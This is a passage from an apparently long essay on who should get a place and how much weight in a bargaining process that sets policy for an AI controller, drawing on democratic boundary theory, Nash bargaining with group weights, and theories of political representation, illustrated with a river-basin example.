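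Two other tests come more naturally to bargainers than to voters. One gives a place to whoever contributes money, computers, data or anything else the project needs. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) cites research that describes the many people whose data trains AI models as "co-designers", although they often don't think of what they do as work and typically get neither pay nor influence. It seems fair that those who help to make something should have a say in its use. But the project can repay contributors in other ways, and people with nothing to contribute may have the most to lose.

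The other test gives a place to whoever could block the project, which is roughly how an implementation-adequate coalition picks its members. This is a sensible way to choose partners but a poor basis for a right to a place, because one of the easiest ways to gain the power to block a project is to gain the power to wreck it.

### Who is in and who is out on one river

Suppose a river rises in a mountain country, crosses a lowland country and reaches the sea. The two governments want an AI controller to operate the dams, set a water quota for every farm and shut off the pumps of anyone who takes too much. Seven groups might claim a place in the bargaining over it.

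| Group | Affected | Subject to it | Contributes | Can block it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The two governments, which own the dams and pay for the controller | In | In | In | In |
| Farmers with quotas | In | In | In, if readings from their pumps count | Out |
| Herders who water their animals on the way through | In | In | Out | Out |
| Fishing families in a third country, near the river's mouth | In | Out | Out | Out |
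| People in a distant city who eat the farmers' grain | In | Out | Out | Out |
| A foreign company that supplies satellite data | In, through its fees | Out | In | In, until someone replaces it |
| A militia outside the basin, within range of the main dam | Out | Out | Out | In |

Only the governments pass every test. A test based on being affected would include nearly everyone, even city people for whom a dry year means slightly more expensive bread. A test based on being subject to the controller would include the herders, who live under its rules for a few weeks a year, but exclude the fishing families, because it never gives them orders. Yet they could lose more than anyone if the dams hold back the fresh water and silt that their fish depend on. The militia qualifies only because it has artillery.

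The fishing families' case also shows how much a place is worth. Suppose the mountain and lowland governments have 4 units and 1 unit, as in the earlier example, the families have 3, and the controller can produce 13 units for the solver to divide freely. If only the governments bargain, the floor doesn't protect the families, because it covers only the parties, and the governments share a surplus of 13 − 5 = 8 units. If a rule guarantees the families their 3 units but gives them no place, the governments share 13 − 8 = 5. With a place, the families get a third of those 5 units in addition to their 3.

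| Position of the fishing families | Mountain government | Lowland government | Fishing families |
|---|---|---|---|
| No place and no protection | 8 | 5 | 0 |
| Protection without a place | 6.5 | 3.5 | 3 |
| A place in the bargain | 5.67 | 2.67 | 4.67 |

Each government is 2.33 units better off keeping the families out than letting them in, so those who already have places have a motive to keep the list short. The political theorist Robert Goodin describes the same motive in *Proximity Principle, Adieu*, where he recalls that middle-class Britons who gained the vote through the Great Reform Act of 1832 were in no hurry to extend it to others.

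Miller warns that giving newcomers a vote may achieve little, since the old majority can carry on as before or even harden its position against them. The fishing families would lose a vote by two to one. But under a status-quo floor they could stop a policy just by refusing it, so a place in this kind of bargain is worth much more than a vote in an election. The 2022 design has no such floor and ends with a weighted majority vote, so Miller's warning applies to it in full.

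### Choosing the parties needs parties

Before the seven groups can vote on which test to use, somebody has to choose them. Political theorists call this the boundary problem. In an influential 1983 account of it, Frederick Whelan argued that democracy is a method by which a group makes decisions, so it cannot settle "the logically prior matter of the constitution of the group". If a second group chose the members of the first, a third would have to choose the second, and so on without end.

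Arrhenius (2004), in *The Boundary Problem in Democratic Theory*, gives the example of a treaty on Northern Ireland's future. The vote could be limited to Northern Ireland or include the whole United Kingdom and the Irish Republic. A unionist and a nationalist may both be dedicated democrats and still disagree about who should vote. Another referendum wouldn't resolve this, because they would disagree about who could vote in that one too. In *The Democratic Boundary Problem Reconsidered*, Arrhenius says that a democratic method is therefore not enough, and that the group using it also has to be the right one. A bargain also needs the right group, because a solver computes utilities only for the parties on its list. If the fishing families were left off, its output wouldn't show that a policy had ruined them.

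Who is affected can also depend on what the parties decide. Suppose someone proposes a canal from the river to a dry valley outside the basin. If the parties approve it, the valley's farmers gain a great deal. If the parties reject it, the valley stays dry, and one could say that the decision has not affected the farmers, so they had no claim to take part. The parties could then justify excluding the farmers by rejecting the canal. Angell and Huseby (2020) argue that any complete version of the all-affected principle must specify, among other things, whether a decision has to affect someone's interests actually, probably or only possibly.

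Arrhenius thinks Whelan's challenge confuses an ideal with a method for making decisions. Utilitarians don't calculate everyone's happiness before each act, but they can use the ideal of greatest happiness to judge the rules of thumb they live by. Similarly, one can judge a list of parties by whether it gives influence to the people whose interests are at stake, without requiring the parties on the list to approve it. This seems right, and it is a good answer to the charge that democratic theory offers no guidance on who should be included. But somebody still has to apply the ideal. Arrhenius grants that his principle is vague and that its implications depend on what counts as an interest, which is one of the things people would dispute about a controller.

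If legitimacy rests on consent, as Simmons holds, the regress hardly arises, because the members are the people who agree to join. But the controller then has no authority over anyone else.

Miller suggests shrinking the problem by adjusting where a decision applies and which matters it covers, as well as who takes part. If the river controller is forbidden to reduce the water and silt that reach the sea, it no longer threatens the fishing families, and their claim to a place becomes much weaker. This approach suits a controller with a local task, but a worldwide limit on hardware has to apply everywhere to work, so its designers cannot narrow its reach to reduce the number of parties with a claim.

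### From the people affected to everyone

In *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007), Goodin answered puzzles like the canal by including everyone whom any possible decision might affect. Since nobody can predict which decisions will come up, this gives nearly everyone in the world a say over nearly everything.

Goodin's *Proximity Principle, Adieu* reaches a similar result from facts about the modern world. When people dealt mostly with those who lived nearby, giving a vote to everyone inside a border came close to including everyone affected. It no longer does, because states now wage war and dump farm surpluses on people far away. The narrower, all-subjected test also extends the vote beyond the border. Many states claim the right to prosecute foreigners who counterfeit their currency or plan terrorism, wherever they do it, so those foreigners are subject to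 those states' laws.

Miller replies that a law gives someone a claim to a vote only if it shapes her life, and that few foreigners even knew they could face American charges for things they might hypothetically do. A controller that enforced limits on computing hardware would be a hard case for him. Strictly speaking, it would bind everyone, but on his reading it would give a claim to chip makers, AI companies and researchers, and hardly to a herder who will never own a powerful computer. She might still have a claim on the other ground, because whether the controller prevents a catastrophe matters as much to her as to anyone.

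The objection that the principle gives everyone a say over everything is stronger for some controllers than for others. Arrhenius thinks Icelanders should have no say over the curriculum in Waco, Texas, but would be entitled to one over the hair spray Waco's teachers use if it destroyed the ozone layer. A controller meant to prevent global catastrophes is more like the hair spray, so an almost universal list of parties is acceptable for that task. It would not be acceptable for the river, because bargaining would probably never end if every distant bread-eater had a veto over the dams. Whelan also worried that the principle would require a different group for every decision. That would be unworkable if the parties had to approve each opening of a sluice gate, but they approve one policy for a fixed term, so they need only one list per term.

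Goodin would keep local matters local and create a higher level of government, with limited powers, for matters that cross borders. Everyone affected by those matters would have one vote at that level. He thinks equal votes are fair if the higher body deals with enough different subjects for people's stakes to even out, but may not be in a special-purpose body such as a water board. The river controller is a kind of water board, so after its founders decided which parties to include, they would still have to decide how much weight each should have. Goodin also warns against asking people how much they have at stake, because they would exaggerate.

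### How AI researchers choose the parties

Seth Baum, who studies catastrophic risks, calls this problem standing. In *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (2020), he argues that designers who want an AI to follow society's ethical views must first decide whose views to include, how to identify them and how to combine them. Different choices produce different results, so society has no single view for the AI to find, and designers cannot leave it to "figure it out". The same argument rules out having a very capable AI draw up the list of parties for a bargained controller. An AI could help by predicting whom a dam would harm, but somebody would first have to tell it whether animals, companies or people not yet born count as parties.

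Much technical work begins after someone has decided who has a claim to a place. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, assume a "stakeholder population" of people whom an AI system will affect, and then ask how to choose a smaller group from it by sampling, election or delegation. A footnote says that some stakeholders, such as small children and animals, might need others to represent them. Counting them as stakeholders is a substantial decision to make in a footnote, although it may well be the right one. Actual practice was much cruder, as developers had mostly used online labour platforms such as Mechanical Turk and Upwork to recruit people to judge their models' outputs.

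Bachmann and colleagues count all affected actors as stakeholders, often including the public at large, but exclude the company that controls the AI because it already has the final say over how the system works. This is nearly the opposite of the implementation-adequate coalition, whose first members would be AI companies. Excluding the company makes sense when measuring how well a system responds to everyone else, but in a bargain, the other parties might reach an agreement that the company then refuses to carry out.

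They also want people to settle questions about the procedure democratically, such as how much weight each group gets, perhaps through a deliberative council with expert advisers. But someone would have to choose the council, which again raises the question of who decides. One of their examples suggests how easily a plausible list of stakeholders can go wrong. A chatbot that helps secondary school students find university programmes has ten stakeholders: the education authorities, the parents' associations and eight educational institutions. The list leaves out the students, who appear only as the users typing in questions.

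### Starting without a vote

Whoever writes the first list of stakeholders has to do so without a mandate from the people on it. One option is to start with every living person, as Eliezer Yudkowsky did in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). He proposed that a superintelligent AI should act on what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be. Two of his reasons for including everyone were to keep the programmers from hijacking humanity's future by counting only themselves, and to avoid giving people a motive to fight over the AI. People have less to gain from building the AI first if it will take account of everyone regardless of who builds it.

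The argument about fighting applies well to a controller. Even a coalition that cared only about its own success might accept it, because rivals without a place have a reason to race or to sabotage the project. People who couldn't fight, like the fishing families, have to rely on the argument about hijacking, which doesn't depend on anyone's strength.

But Yudkowsky's eight billion people would not have to negotiate, because the AI would work out what they would want. Adding another person would therefore not add another veto, though it would if there were a status-quo floor. The commenter who worried about fanatics in the discussion of *A list of core AI safety problems* turned this into a dilemma. If everyone counts, two fanatics with different ideas of who is a heretic are enough to rule out every option, but if some people don't count, the outcome could be very bad for them.

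Separating protection from a place makes the dilemma less severe. Everyone could have a guaranteed minimum, while a smaller group bargained over the rest. In the river example, the fishing families lose 4.67 units if they have neither protection nor a place, but only 1.67 if they have protection alone. The smaller group would still have to justify taking the surplus, but its case would be much easier to make than that of a group that could also take what the families already had.

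Another option is to start with an imperfect list of parties and revise it, which davidad's timer would allow. Miller describes a radical version in which the excluded can always challenge the membership, and he worries that a democracy needs fairly stable members to make coherent decisions. Fixed terms would partly address that worry. Theuns (2021), in *Pluralist Democracy and Non-Ideal Democratic Legitimacy*, rejects both a worldwide electorate and a separate one for each problem, which he thinks makes the puzzle about legitimacy worse. In his view, democratic procedures exist to deal with practical problems, and it makes no sense to hold them to an ideal standard. That argument could also apply to a bargain whose first list had obvious gaps, if outsiders had a real chance of getting in later.

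The floor could take that chance away. Suppose the two governments bargain alone and end the first term with all the available units, 8 for one and 5 for the other. If the second term's floor is whatever each party has when that term begins, giving the fishing families any share would put at least one government below its floor. A provisional list therefore needs a floor that doesn't rise with the first parties' gains, and probably also some outsiders with a say in the revision.

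The remaining option is to borrow an existing list, the world's states. Dalrymple leans this way when he says that states will have to agree on the objectives internationally. States have the practical advantage of being able to make and enforce commitments, and many have elected governments. Miller reports a conservative argument for keeping to states, which is that all boundaries are somewhat arbitrary, so drawing new ones only replaces one arbitrary list with another. He is not convinced, because people have sometimes redrawn borders in ways that made democracy work better.

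Borders can also leave out the people with the most at stake. Arrhenius imagines the United States holding a referendum on whether to test nuclear weapons over Nevada, where the fallout would harm Americans, or near the border, where the wind would carry it into Mexico. Most Americans vote for the border. If only citizens' views count, the decision is democratically impeccable. Local boundaries can cause milder versions of this problem. *Who Decides who Gets to Decide?*, from the Institute for Futures Studies, mentions a referendum on Stockholm's congestion tax in which only the city's residents could vote, although many people living just outside were perhaps the most affected.

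If only the two states that own the river's dams had a place, the fishing families' country would be excluded. Every state could have a place in bargaining over a worldwide controller, so nobody would be left out because of where they live. But a woman whose government persecutes her would then be represented by that government.

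## How counting and weighting groups changes the bargain

Once the founders have a list of parties, they have to decide how much each one counts. The second premise of the argument for legitimacy is that the bargain does this properly. In the Nash solution, the decision takes the form of bargaining weights, the exponents on the parties' gains:

(u₁ − d₁)^w₁ × (u₂ − d₂)^w₂ × … × (uₙ − dₙ)^wₙ

When the parties divide a fixed gain and utility is linear, meaning that a party values its tenth unit as much as its first, each party's share is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. Adding 1% to a party's gain raises the product by roughly w%, where w is that party's weight, so one more unit raises the product in proportion to the party's weight divided by its gain. The product is largest when that ratio is the same for every party. If two parties with weights of 3 and 1 divide 8 units,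 they get 6 and 2. The product is then 6³ × 2 = 432, compared with 375 if they get 5 and 3, and 343 if they get 7 and 1.

### Splitting and merging

Suppose a country of 1.4 billion people and a country of 10 million bargain as two parties with equal weights. Each gets half the gain. If each divides its half equally among its citizens, a citizen of the small country gets 140 times as much as a citizen of the large one.

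The large country could do better by entering as four provinces, which would be four of the five parties and together get four fifths of the gain. A citizen of the small country would still get 35 times as much as a citizen of the large one, and the large country would need 140 provinces to make the shares per citizen equal. But if the small country also split, into ten regions, the four provinces' share would fall to 4/14, or about 29%, although nobody's needs would have changed.

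States have tried to gain weight by being counted as several parties. In 1945 the Soviet Union obtained separate seats at the United Nations for two of its republics, Ukraine and Byelorussia, which gave it three votes in the General Assembly. A company could do the same more easily by registering subsidiaries. Dalrymple's random-dictator rule has the same weakness if each party gets one ticket in the draw. A large country facing one other party has one chance in two of being drawn if it enters whole, and four in five if it enters as four provinces.

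Merging into a single party can reduce a group's share. If three people must all agree before any of them gains anything, each gets a third. If two of them merge, their party gets half, so they get a quarter each, and the remaining person's share rises from a third to half. The economist John Harsanyi pointed this out in 1977, and economists call it the joint-bargaining paradox. Gómez-Rúa and Vidal-Puga, in *Bargaining and membership*, repeat the usual explanation that treating a group as one bargainer reduces several "rights to talk" to one.

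The paradox gives members a reason to leave. If ten fishing villages bargain as one association with a single government, each village gets a twentieth of the gain. If one village leaves and bargains separately, it gets a third, while the other nine get a twenty-seventh each. Those nine then have the same reason to leave, and the process ends with eleven parties getting an eleventh each. Gómez-Rúa and Vidal-Puga prove that members who decide in this short-sighted way always reach a stable arrangement, which in this example is to have no association.

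Merging can benefit a group's members if, without the other parties, they could achieve more together than separately. In an example from *The Harsanyi paradox and the "right to talk" in bargaining among coalitions* (Vidal-Puga, 2005), two people bargain with a third, and each of the two can get 1 unit alone. If they can get 2.5 as a pair, bargaining jointly raises what each can expect from 1.22 to 1.25. If they can get only 2 as a pair, it lowers what each can expect from 1.135 to 1.125. Two governments that could build a rival controller together might therefore gain by negotiating as a bloc, but two villages probably would not.

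The weighted product does not reflect this difference. Hart explains in *Axiomatic Approaches to Coalitional Bargaining* that the straightforward extension of Nash's theory to more than two people covers only unanimous agreement and complete disagreement. Economists have worked on the cases in between for decades, but Ray and Vohra (2025) write that there is still no "widely applicable account" of how people would divide a surplus when some of them could act without the rest. This gap is serious for a controller because four powerful states could easily go ahead without a fifth.

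People in experiments don't always behave as the paradox predicts. In *Decentralized or Collective Bargaining in a Strategy Experiment*, two players could bargain with a third separately or jointly. Theory predicted that they would bargain separately, but many bargained jointly. This didn't significantly change their own payoffs and reduced the third player's, whereas in the paradox the outsider gains.

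### Theories of bargaining among groups

Chae and Heidhues, in *Nash bargaining solution with coalitions and the joint bargaining paradox*, propose a solution that treats each group as an institutional player whose preferences combine those of its members. Bergantiños, Casas-Méndez and colleagues (2007), in *A solution for bargaining problems with coalition structure*, write this solution as a weighted Nash product over individuals, in which each person's weight is 1 divided by the size of her group. A group of three therefore has a total weight of 3 × 1/3 = 1, the same as a person on her own. If the gain is fixed and utility is linear, each member of a group of size c gets 1/(p × c) of the gain, where p is the number of groups. Each member of the merged pair gets 1/(2 × 2), or a quarter.

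The solution assumes that everyone belongs to exactly one group, so it can't represent a Catholic engineer whose country, church and employer all bargain for her. It also assumes that nobody gains unless everyone agrees. One of the axioms that Chae and Heidhues use is that if the members of a group are all alike, one of them can bargain for the rest without changing what anyone gets. This is a reasonable way to model a group of identical people, but it also stops a larger group from getting more in total.

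An earlier version of the 2007 paper, *A Focal-Point Solution for Bargaining Problems with Coalition Structure*, argues that the paradox matters less when groups are fixed and nobody can leave, as when countries negotiate over greenhouse gas emissions. A country is indeed unlikely to break up to get more out of a controller, but this defence only answers the worry about incentives. A citizen of the large country who gets 1/140 of what her neighbour across the border gets could still complain that this is unfair, and her being unable to leave doesn't answer that complaint.

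Chae and Moulin (2004), in *Bargaining among Groups*, derive a whole family of solutions from a consistency axiom and a few other conditions. In each solution, a group's bargaining power is proportional to its size raised to some constant power, α, which can be zero or any positive number. Their axioms do not determine α, although it makes an enormous difference to the two countries:

| α | Large country's share | Small country's share | Gain per citizen, small country relative to large |
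|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 140 times |
| 0.5 | 92.2% | 7.8% | 11.8 times |
| 1 | 99.3% | 0.7% | Equal |
| 2 | 99.995% | 0.005% | 1/140 |

When α is 0, groups count equally and the paradox is strongest. When α is 1, people count equally, and merging or splitting groups changes nothing. When α is above 1, members gain by merging their groups, so everyone would have a reason to join the largest group that would accept them.

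Imai argues in *Coalitional Effect in a Pure Bargaining Problem* that the paradox depends on a group having to act as a single player. If members can sign a contract to share their winnings and still bargain separately, they need not lose anything. In Imai's example, three people divide a sum of money, and two of them value extra money less as they get more of it. Nash bargaining gives those two a quarter each when they bargain separately, but only a third in total when a single player represents them. A contract that pays one of them very little unless the pair does well makes that person a tougher negotiator, and can raise their joint share to two thirds. A solver that accepted such contracts would favor groups that are better at designing them.

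A group's internal rules can also affect its power, even if no one assigns it a weight. In *Group bargaining*, Sethi and Yoo model two groups dividing a fixed surplus. Each group must ratify the deal by its own supermajority. A group's total share rises with the majority it needs for ratification, but doesn't depend on the group's size. A country that needed three quarters of its parliament to approve the controller would therefore have an advantage over one that needed two thirds.

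### Turning a group into a number

A country that enters the bargain as one party has to give the solver a single utility for each policy. If its citizens disagree, somebody must first decide how to combine their preferences. Conitzer and colleagues use a set of 23 votes to show how much that decision can matter. Suppose the votes come from the regions of a country deciding whether to run its dams mainly for farming, fishing or electricity.

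| Number of regions | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Farming | Fishing | Electricity |
| 4 | Farming | Electricity | Fishing |
| 9 | Fishing | Electricity | Farming |
| 4 | Electricity | Farming | Fishing |
| 2 | Electricity | Fishing | Farming |

Three respectable voting methods each give the country a different favourite. If a first choice earns two points and a second choice one, electricity wins with 25 points to 24 for fishing and 20 for farming. Under an instant runoff, electricity has the fewest first choices and drops out, and farming then beats fishing by 12 to 11. Comparing the options in pairs produces a cycle, in which farming beats fishing, fishing beats electricity and electricity beats farming. No set of utilities can represent this cycle, because farming would have to score higher than itself. Ranked pairs breaks the cycle by ignoring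 the narrowest majority, and it puts fishing first.

A better voting rule would not fully solve the problem. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, when there are at least three options, any rule for combining rankings that meets four conditions makes one member a dictator, whose preferences always prevail. The rule must work for any set of rankings, produce a complete and consistent ranking for the group, put one option above another if every member does, and rank any two options based only on how the members rank those two.

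According to Conitzer and colleagues, the general lesson is to relax the last condition. A controller's ranking of two policies can then depend on whether a third is available. With all three options on the list, both the points system and ranked pairs place fishing above farming, but without electricity, farming wins by 12 to 11. The candidate policies come from training runs, so an engineer who decided not to train an electricity policy could reverse the country's official preference between the other two.

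Arrow's theorem applies to rankings, while a bargaining solver uses utilities, which also measure how strongly people prefer one option to another. A group could avoid the theorem by adding up its members' utilities. But those utilities have no common unit, so the group would first have to choose how to weight each member's utilities, which is the same problem that arose between the parties.

Groups may also want things in a negotiation that none of their members would want alone. *The Politics of Bargaining as a Group* (2023) models a group whose members disagree about which deals are good and don't know how much the other side will concede. Every member of this group favours more aggressive offers than she would make by herself, because an aggressive offer reveals more about the other side and so reduces the disagreement within the group. Aggressive offers also make the talks more likely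 to fail.

### A floor under the group

A status-quo floor for a group does not protect each person in it. Suppose a group has three members with 10 units each, and a policy would leave them with 20, 20 and 2. The group's total would rise from 30 to 42 and its average from 10 to 14, and two of the three members would vote for the policy. If the group bargains as a single party, the policy clears the floor even though one member loses four fifths of what she had.

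The group could try to protect her by reporting the utility of its worst-off member instead of the average. That would work here, because the reported utility would fall from 10 to 2. But any single number for the group can hide a member's loss. If the members start with 10, 10 and 4, and a policy gives them 20, 5 and 5, the lowest utility rises from 4 to 5 even though the second member loses half of what he had.

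Chae and Heidhues propose a rule that does better because it keeps the members' utilities separate and considers only outcomes in which no individual falls below her disagreement point. If that point is the status quo, the rule would reject 20, 20 and 2 but allow 16, 16 and 10, which the group could reach if the two winners each gave up 4 units. A group floor would let the winners keep those 8 units, while an individual floor would force them to make the transfer or drop the policy.

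### Counting people instead of groups

The most obvious remedy is to weight each group by its population, which makes α equal to 1 and removes any advantage from splitting or merging. In Vidal-Puga's example, giving larger groups more chances to make proposals raises each pair member's expected payoff to 1.167, so even the pair that could get only 2 units together gains by joining. Vidal-Puga (2012) later found that weighting by size eliminates the paradox in all "convex" games, in which a person adds more to a group the larger it already is.

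If groups are weighted by population, someone has to decide whom to count, and the weight goes to whoever speaks for the people counted. When the framers of the US constitution allotted seats in the House of Representatives, they counted three fifths of each state's enslaved people, which gave more power to the people who enslaved them. Population also doesn't show how much weight to give a company or a university.

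Small countries would probably object too, since 0.7% of the gain is far less than half. But they would keep their veto under a status-quo floor, because weights only affect how the parties share what is left after everyone has reached the floor.

A more thorough remedy is to make each person a party. No group then needs a utility function, and nobody gains by redrawing borders. This would be hard in practice because elicitors would have to learn the preferences of eight billion people, and a floor would give each of them a veto. The founders could draw a random sample, but then the floor would directly protect only the people in it. If a minority makes up one in 10,000 of the population, a sample of 1,000 has less than a 10% chance of including any of its members. In addition, some of the things at stake, such as a people's control of its territory, belong to groups, and a person might reasonably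 want her nation to negotiate about them as a nation.

One compromise is to let groups bargain but apply the floor to individuals. This would protect the member who falls from 10 to 2 without requiring everyone to negotiate. But the solver would need to estimate how each person would fare under the status quo and under every policy. In a large country, almost any policy will leave somebody worse off, such as a researcher who loses her job because of a limit on computing hardware. The designers could compensate her or set the individual floor lower, at a decent minimum. A minimum of 5 units would rule out 20, 20 and 2 but allow 20, 20 and 6, in which the third member loses 4 units while the others gain.

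### What Nash's axioms leave open

Nash derived his unweighted product from four conditions. The outcome must be Pareto-optimal and must not depend on the units in which parties report their utilities. Removing options other than the chosen one must not change the choice. Finally, parties in identical positions must get the same utility. Any positive weights are compatible with the first three conditions, so only the fourth, symmetry, requires the weights to be equal.

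Symmetry applies only after someone has said who the parties are. When the pair bargains against one person, treating people equally gives the pair two thirds and treating groups equally gives it half, so no rule can do both. Bergantiños and colleagues show that the plain Nash solution, applied to individuals, fails the axiom of equal treatment for groups, which Chae and Heidhues's solution satisfies. Being able to work out what follows from either axiom gives mathematicians no special authority to choose between them.

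How to weight groups is a political choice, and people have often settled it by compromise. The US constitution gives every state two senators, however many people live there, and allots seats in the House by population. The delegates who agreed on this in 1787 voted by state, with one vote for each delegation, so the small states already had equal weight when the delegates decided how to weight the states. Parties bargaining over an AI controller would face the same difficulty if they voted on their weights, because they would first have to decide how much each party's vote counted. They could instead require unanimous agreement, which would satisfy someone who bases legitimacy on consent, but then any party could hold out for more weight.

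### Weights that change with events

Even if the parties agree on weights, they may do better by letting those weights change. In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Andrew Critch considers parties who jointly own a machine and disagree about what it will observe. If randomising between policies is possible, every Pareto-optimal policy maximises some weighted sum of the parties' expected utilities, including the one a Nash solver picks. (These weights multiply the utilities and are different from the exponents in the Nash product.) Critch proves that when the parties' beliefs differ, the machine must multiply each party's starting weight by the probability that party gave to what the machine has since observed.

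In the paper's example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake. Each gets 30 units of utility from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Alice is 90% sure that the robot's sensors will show the cake as red, and Bob is 90% sure that they will show it as green. If the robot always cuts the cake in half, each gets 20. If it gives Alice the whole cake when it sees red, and Bob the whole cake when it sees green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both prefer the second policy, which is in effect a bet. Once the robot sees red, Alice's weight is nine times Bob's.

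Such changes can quickly overwhelm the starting weights. Suppose the two countries begin with weights of 140 and 1, in proportion to their populations, and the machine makes three independent observations. Each time, the small country had assigned a probability of 90% to the observed result and the large country 10%, so the small country's relative weight grows ninefold. After the third observation, the small country has more than five times the weight of the large one, a ratio of 729 to 140.

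Both governments would have accepted this in advance, since each expected to win. A citizen of the large country who never believed her government's forecasts might object to losing her share because of them. Like a lottery over policies, the bet can also leave someone below a floor. If Alice and Bob would each have had half the cake under the status quo, the bet is certain to leave one of them with nothing.

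Critch assumes that the parties know one another's beliefs, and admits that they might have reasons to misreport them. If the parties have the same beliefs, fixed weights are enough. Dalrymple's design would come close to shared beliefs if every party accepted the single formal model that the experts check, though a government might approve a model it doesn't believe in to get the bargaining started. The timer creates a further problem for bets that run beyond the first term. When the parties renegotiate, a party that has lost weight has a strong incentive to demand it back, and under a status-quo floor it may be able to block a new policy until it gets it.

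## Who can speak for a group or a nation

After the parties have settled their weights, someone has to tell the solver how good each policy would be for each party. A person can do this for herself, but a nation needs a government, a delegate, a group of citizens or an AI system to do it. The third premise of the argument for legitimacy is that these representatives speak for their parties.

A representative must report the party's preferences accurately, because her report is the solver's only information about the party. She must also have the authority to commit the party, or it may disown the deal afterwards. Nobody should be able to bribe or mislead her into reporting something else.

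Even a loyal representative has a motive to mislead the solver. In the earlier example, two parties share 10 units and have 4 and 1 under the status quo, so the Nash solution gives them 6.5 and 3.5. If the second party's representative claims that its status quo is worth 3 units, the surplus appears to be only 3, and the solver gives the parties 5.5 and 4.5, so the lie gains her party one unit. But if the first party's representative also exaggerates and claims 8, the claims total 11 units, and no policy seems to give both parties what they claim to have already. Each party then loses the 2.5 units it would have gained from an honest deal.

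### What makes someone a representative

Political theorists usually start with Hanna Pitkin, who in 1967 defined representing people as making them "present again". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* sets out the meanings she distinguished. Authorisation is the process, such as an election, that gives a representative her position. Accountability is her constituents' ability to punish her, usually by voting her out. A representative may also resemble her constituents, for example by sharing their experiences, or act for them by advancing their interests. (Pitkin had a further category for symbols, such as a king who stands for his country.)

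If a fishing town elects a rich lawyer, she has authorisation and accountability and may serve the town well, but she doesn't resemble its people. If the government instead picks a fisherman as typical of the town, he resembles its people but has no authority from them. Pitkin thought that authorisation and accountability set no standard for how well a representative does the job. A government can therefore hold office properly and still give the solver a poor account of what its people want.

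People have long disagreed about whose judgement a representative should follow. A delegate, a model associated with James Madison, does what her constituents say they want, while a trustee does what she thinks best. Edmund Burke, the best known defender of trustees, told the voters of Bristol in 1774 that he would betray them if he sacrificed his judgement to their opinion. A delegate might have little to report about limits to computing hardware, because most people have never thought about them. A trustee could always report her own view, but her constituents would find it hard to check.

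Burke also wanted members of parliament to pursue the good of the whole nation, and he denied that parliament was "a congress of ambassadors from different and hostile interests". Bargaining over a controller is much closer to such a congress, so a follower of Burke would have to object to the whole format, however good the representatives were.

More recent theorists put less emphasis on elections, partly because charities, companies and international bodies now speak for people who never chose them. Michael Saward describes representation as a claim to stand for somebody, which an audience may accept or reject. Wendy Salkin argues that a person becomes an informal representative when an audience treats her as speaking for a group, even if she doesn't know or want this. Salkin describes this as a fact about who has influence, not as authorisation.

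Suppose an environmental charity tells the two governments on the river what the fishing families need, and the governments listen. On Salkin's account, this makes the charity the families' informal representative, and the families are probably better off than if nobody had mentioned them. But the governments chose whom to listen to, and they could have picked a charity that asked for less. Bachmann and colleagues suggest that advocacy organisations, civil society groups and regulators could speak for the public on technical questions about AI. These groups may well know more than the public does, but the other side in a bargain should not get to choose the public's representatives.

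Pitkin's distinctions give a rough comparison of the main candidates:

| Representative | Authorisation | Accountability | Resemblance | Acting for the party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elected government | Yes, to govern in general | At the next election | Rarely | Often, with an eye on re-election |
| Unelected government | No | No | Rarely | When it suits the rulers |
| Delegates elected for the bargain | Yes, for this task | Only if they want to stand again | Rarely | If the voters chose well |
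| Citizens chosen by lot | From the organisers, not the public | No | Yes, in the traits the organisers check | Probably, for people like themselves |
| Personal AI advocate | Yes, if the user chose it | The user can replace it | No | If it has learned her interests and its provider lets it pursue them |

### Governments and elected delegates

Governments are the best at making commitments because they can sign treaties and enforce a limit on computing hardware within their borders, which no assembly of citizens could do. Elected governments also have some authority from their people, although few voters will have had an AI controller in mind when they voted.

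An unelected government can commit its country just as firmly, but its reports of the country's utilities are much less trustworthy. Suppose one policy would give the citizens 6 more units of utility but leave the ruler 1 worse off, because it would let people communicate without his police listening. Another would give the ruler 2 and the citizens 1. If the ruler reports his own utilities as the country's, the solver will favour the second policy. He could also use a status-quo floor, which is meant to protect the country, to veto the first policy and protect himself at the citizens' expense.

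Admitting only elected governments would not solve this. Steven Levitsky and Lucan Way describe regimes that hold regular elections, mostly without massive fraud, while the people in power misuse state resources, harass their opponents and keep them out of the media. Somebody would therefore have to decide which elections counted. The citizens of excluded countries would also lose their only representative, and their rulers, having promised nothing, could carry on building AI.

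It might be better to separate making commitments from representing the public. An unelected government could commit itself to a hardware limit without anyone treating its preferences as its people's. The people's preferences would come from someone else, perhaps a random sample of citizens whom researchers could reach safely. The government might refuse to sign on these terms.

A democracy could elect delegates just for the bargain, so that voters would at least know what they were voting about. The threat of losing the next election would do little to discipline these delegates if the controller's timer ran for decades. Jane Mansbridge, who thinks political scientists rely too heavily on such threats, describes an alternative in which voters select representatives who already share their goals. These representatives account for themselves by explaining their decisions and answering questions.

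The solver would make some of this easier, because a delegate has to write down a utility for every policy, and her constituents can compare these numbers with their own wishes. But publishing the numbers too early would help the other side. If the first party's representative knew that the second party's status quo was worth only 1 unit, he could demand almost 9 units for his own party without risking the deal.

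### Citizens chosen by lot

Choosing representatives by lot avoids campaigns and parties. More than 40 organisations in over 25 countries run citizens' assemblies, in which a randomly selected panel hears evidence, discusses a question and makes recommendations. Two assemblies in Ireland helped legalise same-sex marriage and abortion.

The lottery is only partly random. Organisers typically invite thousands of people at random, but the pool for the final draw consists mostly of those who accept, and some groups, such as university graduates, are more likely to do so. Organisers correct for this with quotas, so a panel of 40 might have to include between 19 and 21 women.

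The quotas create a different problem. To fill them, organisers have to give volunteers from under-represented groups a better chance of selection than others. In *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies*, Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues (2021) tested older selection software on data from ten real panels and found that it distributed chances very unevenly. In the largest pool, 1,727 people volunteered for 110 places, an average chance of 6.4%, but some had at most a 0.03% chance, even though panels that included them could have met all the quotas.

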